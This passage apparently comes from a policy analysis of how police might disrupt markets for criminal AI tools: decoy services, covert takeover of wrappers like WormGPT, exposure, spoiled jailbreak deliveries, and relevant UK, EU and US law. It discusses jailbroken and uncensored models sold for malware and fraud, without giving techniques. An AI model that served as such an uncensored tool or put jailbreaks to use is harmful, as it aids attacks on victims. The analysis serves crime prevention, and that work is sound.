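| Covert takeover | Promising: the operator sees requests and payments. Police would have to decide how to answer customers | Possible: police could take over a seller's account along with its rating | Weak: a downloaded model needs no operator. Paid hosting sites are an exception | Weak: police could run a forum, but many of its readers commit no crime |
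| Decoy service | Promising for newcomers: new brands appear so often that one more would not stand out | Possible: an AI company could supply accounts that it monitors | Poor: police would be publishing a harmful model, or one that users soon found to be useless | Limited: a warning page could reach beginners, but they would lose no money |
| Exposure | Promising: police could name the operator, the real model and the records it keeps | Moderate: police could show that sellers sold the same login twice | Weak: copies stay online, and many uploaders break no law | Weak: contributors have little income to lose |
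| Search adverts | Uncertain: they could reach people looking for a brand by name | Poor: many people who want a cheap subscription have no criminal purpose | Poor: most people searching for these models are probably lawful users | Uncertain: people who search for jailbreaks include researchers and the merely curious |
| Spoiled deliveries | Strong if an AI company supplies the model, weak if the operator runs an open-weight one | Strong: the company can cancel the login after the sale | Almost none once the buyer has the files | Strong against prompts, though nobody who got one for free will feel cheated |

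Wrappers are the most vulnerable overall because they have operators who can betray their customers and suppliers who can cut them off. Resold accounts are vulnerable mainly to action by AI companies. Almost none of the methods can reach free models, and disappointed customers can turn to those instead.

### What a free model does to the buyer's choice

In the earlier example, a buyer who already knew the seller paid $100 for a tool worth $200, a gain of $100. Suppose the same buyer could instead use a free model worth only $80 to them, perhaps because it is slower or less capable. Without any risk from the police, the buyer still pays for the tool. A 2 percent chance of a $2,000 loss cuts the expected gain from the tool to $60, so the buyer takes the free model instead. The seller loses the sale, but the buyer gives up only $20 of the original gain and can probably commit much the same crimes.

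Newcomers could lose more. The table uses the invented figures from earlier for a newcomer who faces both the police risk and decoys that don't deliver.

| Illustrative buyer | Gain from paid tool before police action | Gain from paid tool after | Value of free model | Choice after | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning buyer | $100 | $60 | $80 | Free model | $20 |
| Newcomer who can use a free model a little | $60 | −$10 | $30 | Free model | $30 |
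| Newcomer who cannot use one | $60 | −$10 | $0 | Neither | $60 |

All three sales disappear, but only one buyer stops using AI. A police force that counted sales would report complete success.

Free models also lower the risk of identification needed to stop a sale. When the returning buyer had no alternative, police had to raise that risk above 5 percent. With a free model worth $80 to the buyer, anything above 1 percent is enough. Better free models therefore make the trade easier to disrupt but the crime harder to prevent. If free models become worth more than $100 to this buyer, the sale will not happen even without police action.

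This assumes that the free alternative carries no risk, which is roughly true of a model on the buyer's own computer. Operations that erode trust can do little to stop someone who already has such a model and can run it. But some people lack the equipment or the skill, and have to pay an operator or use a lawful chatbot.

Lawful chatbots are riskier for offenders than illicit tools because a lawful chatbot's provider can watch for abuse, close accounts and help the police. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes criminals' frequent reliance on jailbroken public models as a vulnerability. Police might therefore benefit from pushing offenders from criminal wrappers to ordinary chatbots, even if the number of offenders stays the same. But pushing offenders to private models would hide their activity from police.

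### Adding fakes to a market full of fakes

Herley and Florêncio objected to flooding the trade in stolen cards with fake sellers because cheats were already doing it. The objection applies to AI tools too, since Lin and colleagues got nothing from three of the ten services they paid for. But the AI market may be small enough for a few decoys to matter. The newcomer in the earlier example, if worried only about cheats, needed more than half of the sellers to be honest. If seven out of ten sellers were honest, police could bring that share down to half by adding four fake sellers, whereas they would need to add 400 if 700 out of 1,000 were honest.

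Buyers could respond by demanding a free trial or by following the recommendations of people they know. Either would help sellers who have a working product. Police could also inadvertently help these sellers by publishing a list of fake tools, because buyers would know which ones to avoid and the rest would look more reliable.

Police could avoid this by publicising real flaws that many services share, as Hutchings and Holt suggested for phishing kits. For instance, wrapper operators can keep their customers' requests, and some are careless. In July 2023, a WormGPT customer posted an internet address that let anyone use the tool without paying or logging in. Outpost24 also worked out the address of WormGPT's login panel from screenshots that the seller had only partly covered up.

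### What would a police chatbot answer?

A decoy AI service is harder to run than a decoy booter, which never has to launch an attack. If police want to see what a chatbot's customers intend to do, the chatbot has to respond. Useful answers would help someone commit a crime, while repeated refusals would make the service look like another scam. Code that looks plausible but is faulty might waste a beginner's time, though a skilled customer could repair it, and even faulty code can damage a victim's computer. Police who secretly took over a real wrapper would face the same choice with every request.

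Warning visitors before they pay would avoid most of these difficulties, because police would take no money and write no malicious code. They would learn less about each visitor, but a decoy doesn't need to gather much evidence to spread distrust. If police announced that several AI tools advertised over the past year had been theirs, buyers would have reason to doubt the others, including genuine ones. Police would have to name enough decoys to be believed while keeping enough secret that buyers couldn't tell which of the remaining tools were genuine.

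### Are beginners worth deterring?

Beginners are probably the easiest buyers to deter, but they may also do the least harm. That was a strong reason not to try to deter them in 2023, when the tools did so little for unskilled people.

The argument is weaker now. Kapko writes that EvilTokens made cybercrime much easier to enter by combining specialised tools for several kinds of attack in one interface. *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (International Business Times UK, July 2026) reported that a teenager in Japan had allegedly used the chatbot to develop software for an attack on Bandai Namco Filmworks. The attack deleted 46,812 accounts and disrupted the company's services.

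EvilTokens' customers had to find a seller and pay $1,500 before they could start, so distrust might have stopped some of them. But if the allegation is true, the teenager used a chatbot that anyone can open, and no operation against underground sellers would have made a difference. Deterring beginners from buying illicit tools is therefore most useful where lawful services and free models can't do the same job.

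### When is it a crime to sell an AI tool?

In the UK, the EU and the US, whether it is illegal to sell an AI model without safeguards depends largely on what the tool is for and what the seller knew or intended.

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply or offer a program believing that someone is likely to use it to hack or damage computers. Buyers can also face charges if they obtain one in order to commit such an offence. The Fraud Act 2006 covers people who make or supply articles, including software, for use in fraud. London police arrested the alleged EvilTokens operators on suspicion of making such articles and of money laundering.

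EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally sell programs designed or adapted primarily for attacks on computer systems, at least in cases that are not minor. It also covers passwords and access codes sold for that purpose. A general-purpose model without safeguards could fall outside these rules, because attacks are not its main use. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies that develop and deploy AI systems, and would be of little use against an anonymous seller on a forum.

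US federal law has no general offence of selling hacking tools. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans trafficking in passwords and similar access information with intent to defraud, and this ban could apply to stolen AI logins. To convict a tool's maker, prosecutors usually have to show that the maker conspired with customers or knowingly helped them commit a crime.

Advertisements can become evidence against sellers. WormGPT's seller promised a tool for "all sorts of illegal stuff", but it was later described on its channel as uncensored rather than criminal. At the same time, the seller was telling forum members that it could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss. If other sellers describe their products more vaguely to avoid incriminating themselves, buyers will know even less about what they are paying for.

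Microsoft's lawsuits are civil cases, which let the company seize websites before it knows who runs them. In June 2026, it used RICO, an American law against racketeering, to pursue the developers and users of two malware families together. A civil court can't send anyone to prison, and criminal penalties may come much later. Microsoft seized Fake ONNX's domains in November 2024, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison 15 months later, in February 2026. That is a long delay if the aim is to deter people from buying from the next service.

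Velasco, Flores Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence*, want new laws that criminalise the use of language models for crime and clarify what AI companies are responsible for. A specific offence could reduce how much prosecutors have to argue about a tool's purpose. But fraud and hacking are already illegal whatever software the offender uses, and a loosely worded ban might also apply to security researchers who test these tools.

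### What Europol and the Turing Institute propose

Europol calls the dark web an important hub for malicious language models. It also finds that markets now close before they can build up many users, which leads to "widespread mistrust" among the people who remain. Sellers of AI tools on those markets will have little time to earn a reputation. Europol wants police to adopt AI, work more closely with technology companies and get better access to their data, and it calls for stronger rules on data retention and lawful access. These measures are mainly for identifying offenders, but they could also support operations that erode trust, because a warning is more convincing if police can often find out who is behind an account.

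*AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), a report by the Alan Turing Institute with Lancaster University, proposes an AI Crime Taskforce within Britain's National Crime Agency. The taskforce would collect data from police across the UK on how criminal groups use AI, and work with companies and the security services to make it harder for those groups to adopt it. The report also recommends a working group at Europol and faster use of AI by police against criminal networks (Lancaster University, *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*). Burton, the lead author, judges that criminals are still at an early stage in using AI but sees evidence that their use is accelerating substantially.

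The report also recommends using police intelligence to guide the testing of AI models, so that the models comply with fewer criminal requests. This comes closer to an operation that erodes trust. If officers found a jailbreak on sale, they could pass it to the company whose model it worked on. Once the company fixed the flaw, the jailbreak would stop working for every buyer, and buyers would have a grievance against the seller. The method wouldn't work on open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

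The government's researchers are more tentative. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the UK AI Security Institute says that it is still exploring possible changes to models and to how companies release them, and doubts that any single approach will be enough. The institute also analyses anonymised records of how people use AI and plans to test consumer apps built on existing models, which might reveal misuse that forum posts do not.

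The proposed taskforce could also fill a gap in the evidence. The published accounts of WormGPT, Storm-2139 and EvilTokens describe what happened to the sellers, but not what most of their customers did afterwards. Police who hold a service's records could check whether its customers later appear in another service's records, and whether the crimes linked to them continue. The second check would matter more, because the first would miss customers who switched to a private model.
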